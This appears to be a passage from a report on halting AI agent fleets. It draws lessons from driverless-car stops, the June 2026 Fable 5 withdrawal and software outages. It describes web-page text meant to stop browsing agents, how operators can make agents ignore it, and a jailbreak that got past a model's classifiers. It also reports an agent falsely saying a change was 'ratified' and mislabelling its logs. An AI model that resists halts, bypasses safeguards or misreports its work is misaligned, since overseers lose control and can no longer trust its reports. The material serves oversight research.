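| Text on the page | Average conditional halt rate, all models | Harmful tasks halted, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 46.3% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.9% | 1.6% |
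| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 50.0% | 22.0% |

The direct command stopped almost every legitimate task but only about half of the harmful ones. AutoGuard did better, presumably because it prompts the model to judge the task, but it still stopped most legitimate tasks. The optimised characters stopped almost no harmful tasks but disrupted many legitimate ones.

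When a whole fleet has to stop, it doesn't matter that some copies are doing harmless work. But a web page can't restrict its message to one fleet. If a bank put the direct command on its payments page to stop a faulty agent, it would also stop other companies' agents that were working properly. Lee and colleagues suggest putting such text only where agents can do the most harm, such as payment pages and account settings.

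The method works worst when the agent's operator has prepared for it. In one set of tests, the agent's standing instructions were to ignore any attempt by a web page to stop it. AutoGuard's conditional halt rate fell to 16.4 per cent, and the direct command's to 7.7 per cent. Removing a model's safety training had a less predictable effect. An open-weight model altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests still stopped for AutoGuard in 39.5 per cent of runs and for the direct command in 36.4 per cent, but almost never for the legal notice.

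That result is mildly encouraging for open weights, since a website can sometimes stop a copy that the developer can't reach. But every figure applies only to agents that have read the text. Some agents read only part of a page, and many will never visit a site that carries the message. If half the copies in a fleet came across AutoGuard and 47.1 per cent of those stopped, fewer than a quarter of the fleet would stop. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested only agents that browse websites. They didn't measure whether the harmful tasks succeeded, so an agent that didn't halt may still have failed at its task.

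A halt in KILLBENCH also ends only one task. The program stays on the machine, and its owner can restart it, possibly with instructions to ignore the page next time.

These methods depend on a weakness that developers have good reason to remove. An agent that obeys a stranger's command to stop may also obey a stranger's command to send money, so developers try to train models to ignore instructions in web pages. As that training improves, direct commands to stop will work less often. A text like AutoGuard might keep working for longer, because it tries to persuade the model that the task is wrong.

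Lee and colleagues regard these texts as a stopgap and would prefer an authenticated channel through which a website could state rules that agents must follow. A well-behaved agent could then obey a genuine stop order and ignore a forged one, as GameOver Zeus did with commands from the criminals who ran it. The channel would still work only if whoever runs the agent chose a harness that uses it.

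## What a stopped system does next: lessons from driverless cars

A driverless car is safe if it stops at the kerb, but not if it stops in the fast lane. An agent that halts partway through a job can leave things in just as bad a state. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk AI system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that laws that mention interruption rarely specify what counts as one.

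Operators of driverless cars have had to work out on public roads what a stopped car should do next. Their fleets are a useful comparison because hundreds or thousands of cars run the same software, and large numbers of them have stopped at once, sometimes on purpose and sometimes not.

### Kinds of stop

The safe state depends on the machine. A lift is safe when it stands still with its brakes on, while an aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop until it lands. In automated driving, the safe state is usually called a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Stopping at the kerb is usually best, but a car that can't reach the kerb may stop in its lane. "Minimal" means the risk is as low as the car can make it, so a stopped car may still be in danger.

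IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a stop under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a stop under control and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop may make a factory robot drop a heavy part if its gripper needs power to hold on. A category 1 stop gives the robot time to put the part down. After a category 2 stop, the robot can hold the part still and resume later, but a fault could also set it moving again. The standard therefore doesn't accept category 2 for emergency stops.

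Perez instead sorts stops into four types by what makes them difficult. With an escalator, anyone can see the danger and stopping usually makes riders safer, so the main difficulty is getting somebody to press the stop button. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he died ten days later.

A process plant, such as a refinery, is dangerous to stop because it holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Simply cutting the power can cause the toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. On a railway, a stopped train affects the trains behind it, so drivers, signals and controllers have to coordinate. Perez's last type is agentic AI, which can combine all these difficulties. In addition, several companies may each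 control only part of the system, and the system may resist being stopped.

Driverless cars share problems with both the plant and the railway. Moving a car out of traffic takes several steps, any of which can go wrong, and a hundred stationary cars can block a city's streets.

### Cruise: a car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. But its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many kinds of collision, so the car set off again, dragging the pedestrian. Autoblog (2023) gives the distance as 20 feet.

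The car had already stopped, and it did the further harm while moving toward a better place to stop. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it depends on the software correctly identifying what has just happened. In a letter about the recall, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, warned that further movement after a crash could injure someone or cause another collision. With Cruise's corrected software, the car would have stayed where it was.

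Cruise at first misrepresented the crash (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). California suspended the company's permit, calling its cars a risk to the public, and Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide, according to Shepardson. The pause began on 26 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars.

Cruise had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often the fault might recur. It found that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover the shorter distance in about 15 weeks and the longer one in just under three years. A person can fall in front of a car on any street, so Cruise couldn't have avoided the fault by keeping its cars off certain roads. It kept only its supervised test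 cars running, with the corrected software.

### Waymo: a cautious stop repeated 1,593 times

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes waits for a remote employee to confirm that it can go.

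At about 5 pm these requests began arriving much faster than usual, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it apparently counted each stop as a separate car.

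More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA. Waymo resumed service the day after the power cut, except where the electricity was still off. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to tell officials how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold for a Waymo representative. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars'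 software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car if somebody answers soon. Waymo wouldn't disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, but an example with invented numbers shows how the arrangement can fail. Suppose a company has 800 cars, each needing help once every 200 minutes, and each request takes half a minute to answer. That makes four requests a minute, enough to keep two people busy. The company employs 20, which seems like more than enough.

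Then a power cut makes each car request help after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can answer 40 requests a minute, but 800 moving cars would send 80. The queue grows until about 400 cars are stationary at any moment and each car spends as long waiting as driving. An outage that disrupts a whole fleet of agents at once could have the same effect if the agents stop and ask a person for approval whenever they meet something unexpected.

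Waymo has since set up an internal alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The alert should be more useful in a new kind of emergency, because staff can respond to a surge before they know its cause.

### Apollo Go: a hundred cars stopped in traffic

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped and blocked roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars were affected. Police attributed the stop to a "system failure".

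More than five months after the outage, Baidu still hadn't published its cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed a "minimal risk" procedure by stopping where they were. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software.

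If that explanation is right, the cars failed closed, as an agent does when its lease lapses. That put people in danger because the cars were in moving traffic. (Anyone able to cut the connection could presumably stop the fleet the same way.) One passenger told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and that a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer his calls.

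Police reported no injuries, but other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes a driver who hit one he couldn't avoid and badly damaged the front of his car. Neither Baidu nor the police seem to have said how long it took to clear the roads.

ChinaEVHome reported that the cars were running normally the next morning, but FintecDaily says Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan that day and resumed it only in August, in some suburbs. FintecDaily's account seems more reliable, since it was published months later and draws on accounts from users who saw the cars return.

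Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a driverless car's own software to handle a lost connection instead of leaving it to remote staff.

An agent's harness could do the same. The lease has a known expiry time, so after a missed renewal the harness can stop taking on new work and use the remaining time to finish or undo what is already open. The five-minute lease described earlier would leave about four minutes, which should be plenty for most single steps, but the harness must be able to wind the work down without the controller's help.

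### Repairing a fleet while it runs

When a manufacturer recalls cars for a hardware defect, it writes to the owners and asks them to bring their cars to a garage. Some never do, and their cars stay on the road with the defect. Under US law, it is also a recall when the manufacturer corrects a defect over the air, by sending new software through the internet, although the car doesn't have to go to a garage.

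Waymo can quickly update every car in a recall over the air. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that might enter construction zones on freeways. Waymo began updating them on 16 June and had finished by 29 June, three days before it submitted the report. Some recalls mostly document a change already made. In May 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 cars with software older than a release from November 2024.

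Waymo's recalls are fast partly because it owns every car it recalls. A company that sells cars to the public can send out the same kind of update, but it can't make sure every owner installs it. An AI developer faces the same limit when its customers run the agent harness.

| Recall report | Cars | Fault | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus was still stopped | All cars updated by 17 November 2025 |
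| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Driving limits in force on all cars; final repair in development |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | All cars updated by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals | Reported update for hand signals; repair for closed lanes in development |

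Waymo kept its service running during these repairs by withdrawing cars only from the conditions in which the fault appeared. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross and kept going at a lower speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather rules the same day so all 3,791 cars would avoid faster roads that were likely to flood. After seven cars entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a software update. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

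This approach works when an operator can tell in advance where a fault will occur. It also helps that cars can take an update one at a time, between trips. A provider could similarly remove one of an agent's tools and leave the others. If the invoice agent started paying the wrong suppliers, for example, the company could revoke its permission to make payments and let it keep matching invoices to delivery records. Nobody could do this safely with an agent that was misusing its tools unpredictably, just as Cruise couldn't predict the streets where someone might fall.

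Installing an update on every car doesn't prove that the update works. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the school-bus repair in November 2026. Most of the incidents the regulator knew of had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software.

Waymo's freeway problems came back after an earlier fix. California barred the company from its freeways in November 2026, after three cars drove into construction zones and another tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo recalled its whole fleet, which Rivers puts at 4,488 cars (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). An operator that repairs a fleet while it runs therefore has to keep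 checking for the old fault after the update and be ready to restrict the fleet again.

In several of these faults, as in Cruise's crash, the car stopped, but its software then moved it when it should have stayed still. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign. The hand-signal recall also concerned cars that didn't stay stopped. A category 2 stop carries this risk, and so does pausing an agent. A paused copy should resume only when someone outside it gives the order, not when it judges that the danger has passed.

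### Safe states for software agents

Killing an agent's process resembles a category 0 stop. Letting the agent finish its current step and then revoking its credentials resembles category 1, and pausing it with its context and credentials intact resembles category 2. The best choice depends on what the agent is doing and how much work counts as one step.

Suppose an agent is moving ten million customer records from an old database table to a new one in batches of 10,000. The database treats each batch as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If someone kills the agent in the middle of a batch, the database undoes that batch, so the stop doesn't damage any records. But some records are now in the new table and the rest are still in the old one, so a website that reads only one table will appear to have lost some customers.

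A safe state here is one where every record is in a known place and the website can find it. The company could move everything back, or it could stop between batches if the agent has logged its progress and the website can read both tables. Finishing the current batch adds a few seconds, while finishing the migration could take hours. Changes to the structure of the tables need more care because some databases, including MySQL, make each change permanent immediately. A halt between two changes can therefore leave a structure that neither the old nor the new version of the website can use.

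There may be no safe point to stop an agent partway through a trade. For example, an agent might buy £1 million of shares and stop before placing a hedge, a second trade that would gain about as much as the shares lose if the market falls. If the market then drops 2 per cent, the firm loses about £20,000 that the hedge would have covered. Orders that the exchange has accepted but not yet filled can also go through after the agent has stopped. The safe state is therefore one with no open orders and no more market exposure than the firm has agreed to bear.

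In that example, finishing the step means placing the hedge. But in one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Reversing those sales would be slow, costly and only partly effective. Every further step makes the loss worse, so the owner should stop the agent immediately.

Suppose an agent that messages a clinic's patients has told one of them to stop taking a medicine and is about to say which one to take instead. Stopping the agent immediately would leave the patient without either medicine, but letting it finish could be worse if it is wrong about the new one. To be in a safe state, the patient needs complete instructions that a clinician vouches for and a person to contact. Without that contact, the patient may keep writing to an agent that no longer answers, like the passenger in Wuhan whose app still showed an active trip.

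The choice between stopping now and finishing the step can be put as a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that the fault will spoil the rest of the step, D the damage if it does, and I the expected cost of interrupting. Finishing is better when

p × D < I

If interrupting the trade would cost £5,000 on average and a bad order would cost £100,000, the agent should finish only if the chance of a bad order is below 5 per cent. At the start of an emergency, nobody is likely to know the chance that precisely. An agent under an attacker's control should almost always stop at once, because the attacker could make the last step as harmful as possible.

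It is often better to stop the agent immediately and have something else finish the step. Process plants already do this. Perez describes automatic shutdown systems, with their own sensors and valves, that bring a plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also sends the plant towards that state. For software agents, an operator could write a short program for each risky task, with its own credentials and no language model. The program might cancel open orders and place a standard hedge, restore a half-migrated table, or tell a patient not to change any medicine until a nurse calls.

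A halt that lets copies finish a step needs a deadline. In the million-copy fleet described earlier, 30 extra seconds would allow up to 3 million more actions. A copy that hasn't finished by the deadline should stop wherever it is, and the fixed program should deal with the rest.

Operators also have to plan for all the copies reaching their safe states at the same time. If the clinic's agent had 300 conversations open and a nurse needed five minutes to take over each one, three nurses would need more than eight hours. The clinic could manage this only if the nurses took urgent patients first, and the agent would have to flag those patients before it stopped.

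## What a mass halt costs, and how systems restart

Even if every copy in a fleet stops safely, the people who relied on the fleet have to manage without it until it comes back. The clearest evidence of how this affects them dates from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all its customers in a single evening.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that seem dangerous, especially those about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

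On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned the US government that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026)). The directive covered people abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

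American customers lost access too, although the directive didn't bar them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a request comes from, but not the sender's citizenship. To be sure of excluding every foreigner, Anthropic had to exclude everyone. Its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the usual replacement for Fable 5.

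Some access continued after Anthropic announced the suspension. IsDown (2026), which tracks companies' status pages, lists Anthropic's notice at 8.50 pm. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also offered the models, and Anthropic had to ask it to revoke access for all users in all regions. AWS posted a notice about this, apparently at 9.26 pm, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by the programmer Willison (2026), describes a script he was running that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9.58 pm, and the script got an error at 9.59.

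Fable 5 was therefore still answering at least one customer more than an hour after the notice, and more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Refusing inference is quick, so Anthropic presumably spent most of that time deciding and preparing. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials were still arguing their case after learning that the controls were coming.

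### Why the government acted

According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. The government says officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. In posts quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026), Sacks argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so a failure of the guardrails would give the wrong people access to Mythos's hacking abilities.

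Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials had called at 1 pm, given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and cited only a "national security threat".

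Both sides agree that a bypass existed. Anthropic later ran its own tests on the one case in which Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a vulnerability, and found that every other model it tried could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The tests don't settle the legal question of whether the government was entitled to act on what it knew that Friday.

The government was worried about what people might do with the model, and nobody had accused the running agents of misbehaving. An agent that switched to Opus 4.8 and kept working complied fully with the directive. If the agents themselves caused the emergency, that switch might defeat the purpose of the halt.

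### What happened to agents in mid-task

The error message Willison received included a recommendation to use Opus 4.8. The withdrawal stopped some agents but only switched others to an older model, depending on their harnesses.

GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models available. Notion removed Fable 5 from its personal agent but moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists the Notion incident as minor, although it lasted almost 19 days.

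Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, automatically rerouted its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Spiro (2026) claims on the company's behalf that the agents had no downtime. They may still have done their work less well after the switch.

*Stranded in the Slow Zone* (Tim O'Reilly, 2026) describes how Gene Kim, who writes books about running software reliably, found that an agent can keep running and still go badly wrong. Kim had used Fable 5 to finish a personal archive of screenshots, videos and meetings, which several long-running agents maintained across about 50 code repositories. On the evening of 12 June, the two agents he relied on for judgement dropped to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation.

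Kim turned off the timers that started work automatically, five on one agent and seven on another, and a separate schedule. A scheduled job still ran at 3 a.m., much as the invoice agent's payment program would have.

Few of the faults were obvious, and the dashboard stayed green throughout. One agent labelled its log entries "Fable" all day while running on Opus. A change reached the main version of the code with a note that it had been "ratified", though nobody had ratified it.

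Part of the trouble was that Fable 5 had built tools that Opus 4.8 couldn't operate. The help text for the most important one was out of date and omitted a working command. Fable 5 would check the source code, see that the help text was wrong and run the command, but Opus 4.8 read the help text and stopped. Kim stabilized the system within a few hours, after finding documentation that Fable 5 had drafted but never filed. Two new Opus sessions managed with those drafts alone.

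Kim gives the only detailed account of agents interrupted mid-task, and it concerns one man's personal project. Cheong and Applegate report in *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project after US government* that Sean McDonnell, a British business owner, also lost Fable 5 partway through a project but had a backup plan.

*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban on Fable 5, arguing that it disarmed the people who protect computer systems. Al Carns, a British MP, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but he did not name any, and no reports of harm to patients seem to have followed.

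The June halt did less damage because it came early. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, and most large companies had not yet built anything substantial on it, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*. The same halt a year later, with payments and patient messages depending on the model, could do far more damage, so the June episode is a poor guide to the effects of halting an established fleet.

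### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. The government approved its use by a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide through its own products on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform as quickly as it could. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day (TraeAI, 2026), and Notion closed its incident that evening.

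Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

Perez calls this a structured reopening because it went in stages and depended on evidence. It was also improvised. None of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume.

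The tests covered Anthropic's safeguards but not the customers' agents, some of which didn't go back to the model when it returned. At Cosmic, any agent that had moved to Opus 4.8 stayed there until its owner switched it back. This is inconvenient but probably safer than sending every agent back to a model that now refuses some requests it used to accept.

### Fleets stopped by accident

Four older failures give a better idea of the damage a mass halt does when people already depend on the fleet. In three of them, a central change or an oversight disabled software on a huge number of machines. In the fourth, a trading firm urgently needed to stop its software and couldn't. The figures come from the companies' reports, Microsoft's estimate of the number of Windows machines, and an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

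| Case | Cause | How fast it spread | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows machines in 78 minutes | About 97 per cent back after six days |
| Firefox add-ons, 4 May 2019 | Expired certificate | Over 24 hours, as each browser ran its daily check | First repair in under 12 hours; some users waited days |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Blank fields in a new policy | Worldwide within seconds | Fault disabled in 40 minutes; one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
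| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Old code left on one of eight servers | From the opening of the market | 45 minutes, with a loss of over $460 million |

CrowdStrike, which now sells a kill switch for agents, makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its update supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20. When the software tried to read the extra one, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that received it crashed again whenever they started, so they couldn't download the correction. Staff had to go to many of them, start them in a restricted mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key.

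Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. According to the airline, the software that assigned crews couldn't process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. Delta's experience suggests that the harm from a halt includes the backlog it leaves. If a company's invoice agent stops for two days, the company misses two days of payments, and the agent then has two days' extra invoices to process, some of which staff have already paid by hand.

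Firefox checks that each add-on carries a valid signature. In 2019 Mozilla, which makes the browser, let a certificate behind those signatures expire. Nearly all Firefox add-ons depended on that certificate. Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox, lost an add-on that blocks potentially harmful scripts. Halting software that protects people can therefore leave them exposed, and the cybersecurity leaders made the same complaint about Fable 5.

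Firefox runs the signature check every 24 hours, at different times for different users, so Mozilla could limit the damage by first switching off the check for browsers that hadn't yet run it. It sent the repair through a system it normally used for experiments. That was much faster than releasing a new version of Firefox, but it didn't reach people who had turned experiments off.

### Google Cloud's red button

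The Google Cloud outage is unusual because a deliberate halt ended it. The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's limits. In May 2025 Google added a new kind of check, with code that couldn't handle blank fields. The code didn't run until 12 June, when somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

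Google's engineers had built a "red button" that turned off the new check without shutting down the rest of Service Control. They identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready to use after about 25, and finished applying it everywhere within 40. The button worked quickly because they had built it along with the feature, and it did little harm because customers could manage without a check that had never been in use before.

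The smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed to read. Engineers had to limit how fast the copies started and send some traffic to other databases. Google said the software should have used randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits a random time before each retry and doubles the average wait after every failure. The randomness keeps thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment.

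Google's public status page ran on the systems that had failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Similarly, an operator who uses AI agents to manage emergencies could lose them during one if they belong to the fleet that has to stop. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when the directive barred its foreign employees from the models they worked with.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

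Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In July 2012 it installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once controlled an abandoned function, and the code for that function was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code. The function was supposed to count the shares it had bought or sold and stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved that counting elsewhere years before, so the server kept sending orders.

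In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. The SEC found that the account where these trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that Knight hadn't connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them.

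Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault while the server was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then ran the old code too, and they also began sending bad orders. An operator who rolls back a faulty agent takes a similar risk, because an older version may not work with settings, tools or data that have changed since. Knight would have been safer cutting the servers off from the exchanges before looking for the cause.

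Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Its 2011 revenue was about $1.4 billion, or about $5.6 million per trading day, so closing the firm for a day would have cost less in revenue than one more minute of the fault. Nobody knew that at 9.31 that morning, but Knight could have worked out in advance what a day's closure would cost and set an automatic stop at a loss well below what the firm could survive.

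An automatic stop will sometimes trigger by mistake, and the harm depends on how easily the system restarts. A mistaken halt is a nuisance if somebody can reverse it in a minute, but a disaster if technicians have to visit millions of machines. Faster restarts therefore let an operator halt the fleet on weaker evidence.

### Stopping part of a fleet

Halting only the copies at risk of doing harm would avoid much of the disruption. An operator can divide a fleet by region, customer or capability, but this works only if the operator set up the groups beforehand and the fault is confined to some of them.

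Google Cloud's separate regions didn't contain the fault because the database copied the bad policy to all of them at once. Regions limit damage only if changes reach them one at a time. In the Fable case, a halt by region wouldn't have satisfied the directive, which also applied to foreigners inside the United States.

Stopping by customer would have come closer. The 26 June approval for selected US organisations shows that the government would accept a list of approved users, at least for Mythos 5. To keep Fable 5 running for Americans on 12 June, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality, and it said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Checking all their passports in case a government asked would be expensive and intrusive, and many people would object. It may be more realistic to verify large business customers, who could vouch for their own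 staff.

A partial halt is no more reliable than the mechanism that separates the stopped part from the rest. To address the worry about hacking, Anthropic could have halted Fable 5 by capability, blocking every cybersecurity request, or every request to work on code, and allowing everything else. But it would have needed classifiers to recognise those requests, and the government's complaint was that someone had got past the classifiers.

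Revoking the invoice agent's permission to make payments is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on a classifier to recognise a payment request. Google's red button was this kind of halt. It removed one function and restored the service. The choice is harder when nobody can tell which function is at fault, and Knight's losses are a reason to stop everything first and then restore the parts that prove harmless.

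### Fallbacks and drills

A fallback model keeps work going during a halt. Gartner advised companies to choose a fallback for each kind of work according to its risk, rather than accept the default, and to pause work where lower quality or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. Some jobs would then go back to people. An agent that summarises documents can probably switch to an older model at once. An agent that messages a clinic's patients should hand its conversations to a nurse, because nobody has checked how the older model would continue them.

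The provider also needs a way to forbid switching to a fallback model when the agents themselves are the danger, which was not the case in June. It could return one error code that permits a fallback and another that means the harness must stop, and refuse requests for any of its models from accounts that ignored the second. It would have no control over a harness that switched to another company's model.

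Fallback models can fail too. IsDown lists raised error rates on Opus 4.8 from 10.03 pm on 12 June, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. A rush of rerouted agents may not have been the cause, since Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar problem on 8 June, before Fable 5 was on sale. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another on 17 June, which lasted 42 minutes, but gives no cause. Whatever the explanation, agents that had all moved to Opus 4.8 as their fallback were exposed to the same errors.

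Switching off the main model on purpose shows whether a fallback works. Netflix does something similar with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random so that engineers have to build services that survive it. A company that waits for a warning before its first drill may not have time to finish it. Kim began preparing a drill after a friend told him that Fable 5 would go away in ten days. He planned to have it write full documentation and then see whether a fresh Opus session could run everything from that alone, but the model disappeared about a day later.

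A useful drill would look for the kinds of faults Kim encountered. Staff could check whether the logs record which model actually answered each request, and whether any scheduled jobs still run after the operator believes it has stopped them all. They could also give the agents a few tasks with known answers, since a dashboard can be green when the work is wrong. The drill will interrupt some work, so it makes sense to begin with a small group of agents doing unimportant tasks.

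Kim later tried OpenAI's coding agent and was surprised that he could move his prompts over with almost no effort. That switch was planned. Switching providers in the middle of a task is likely to be harder, because the new model has to continue from a different model's record.

### Restarting in stages

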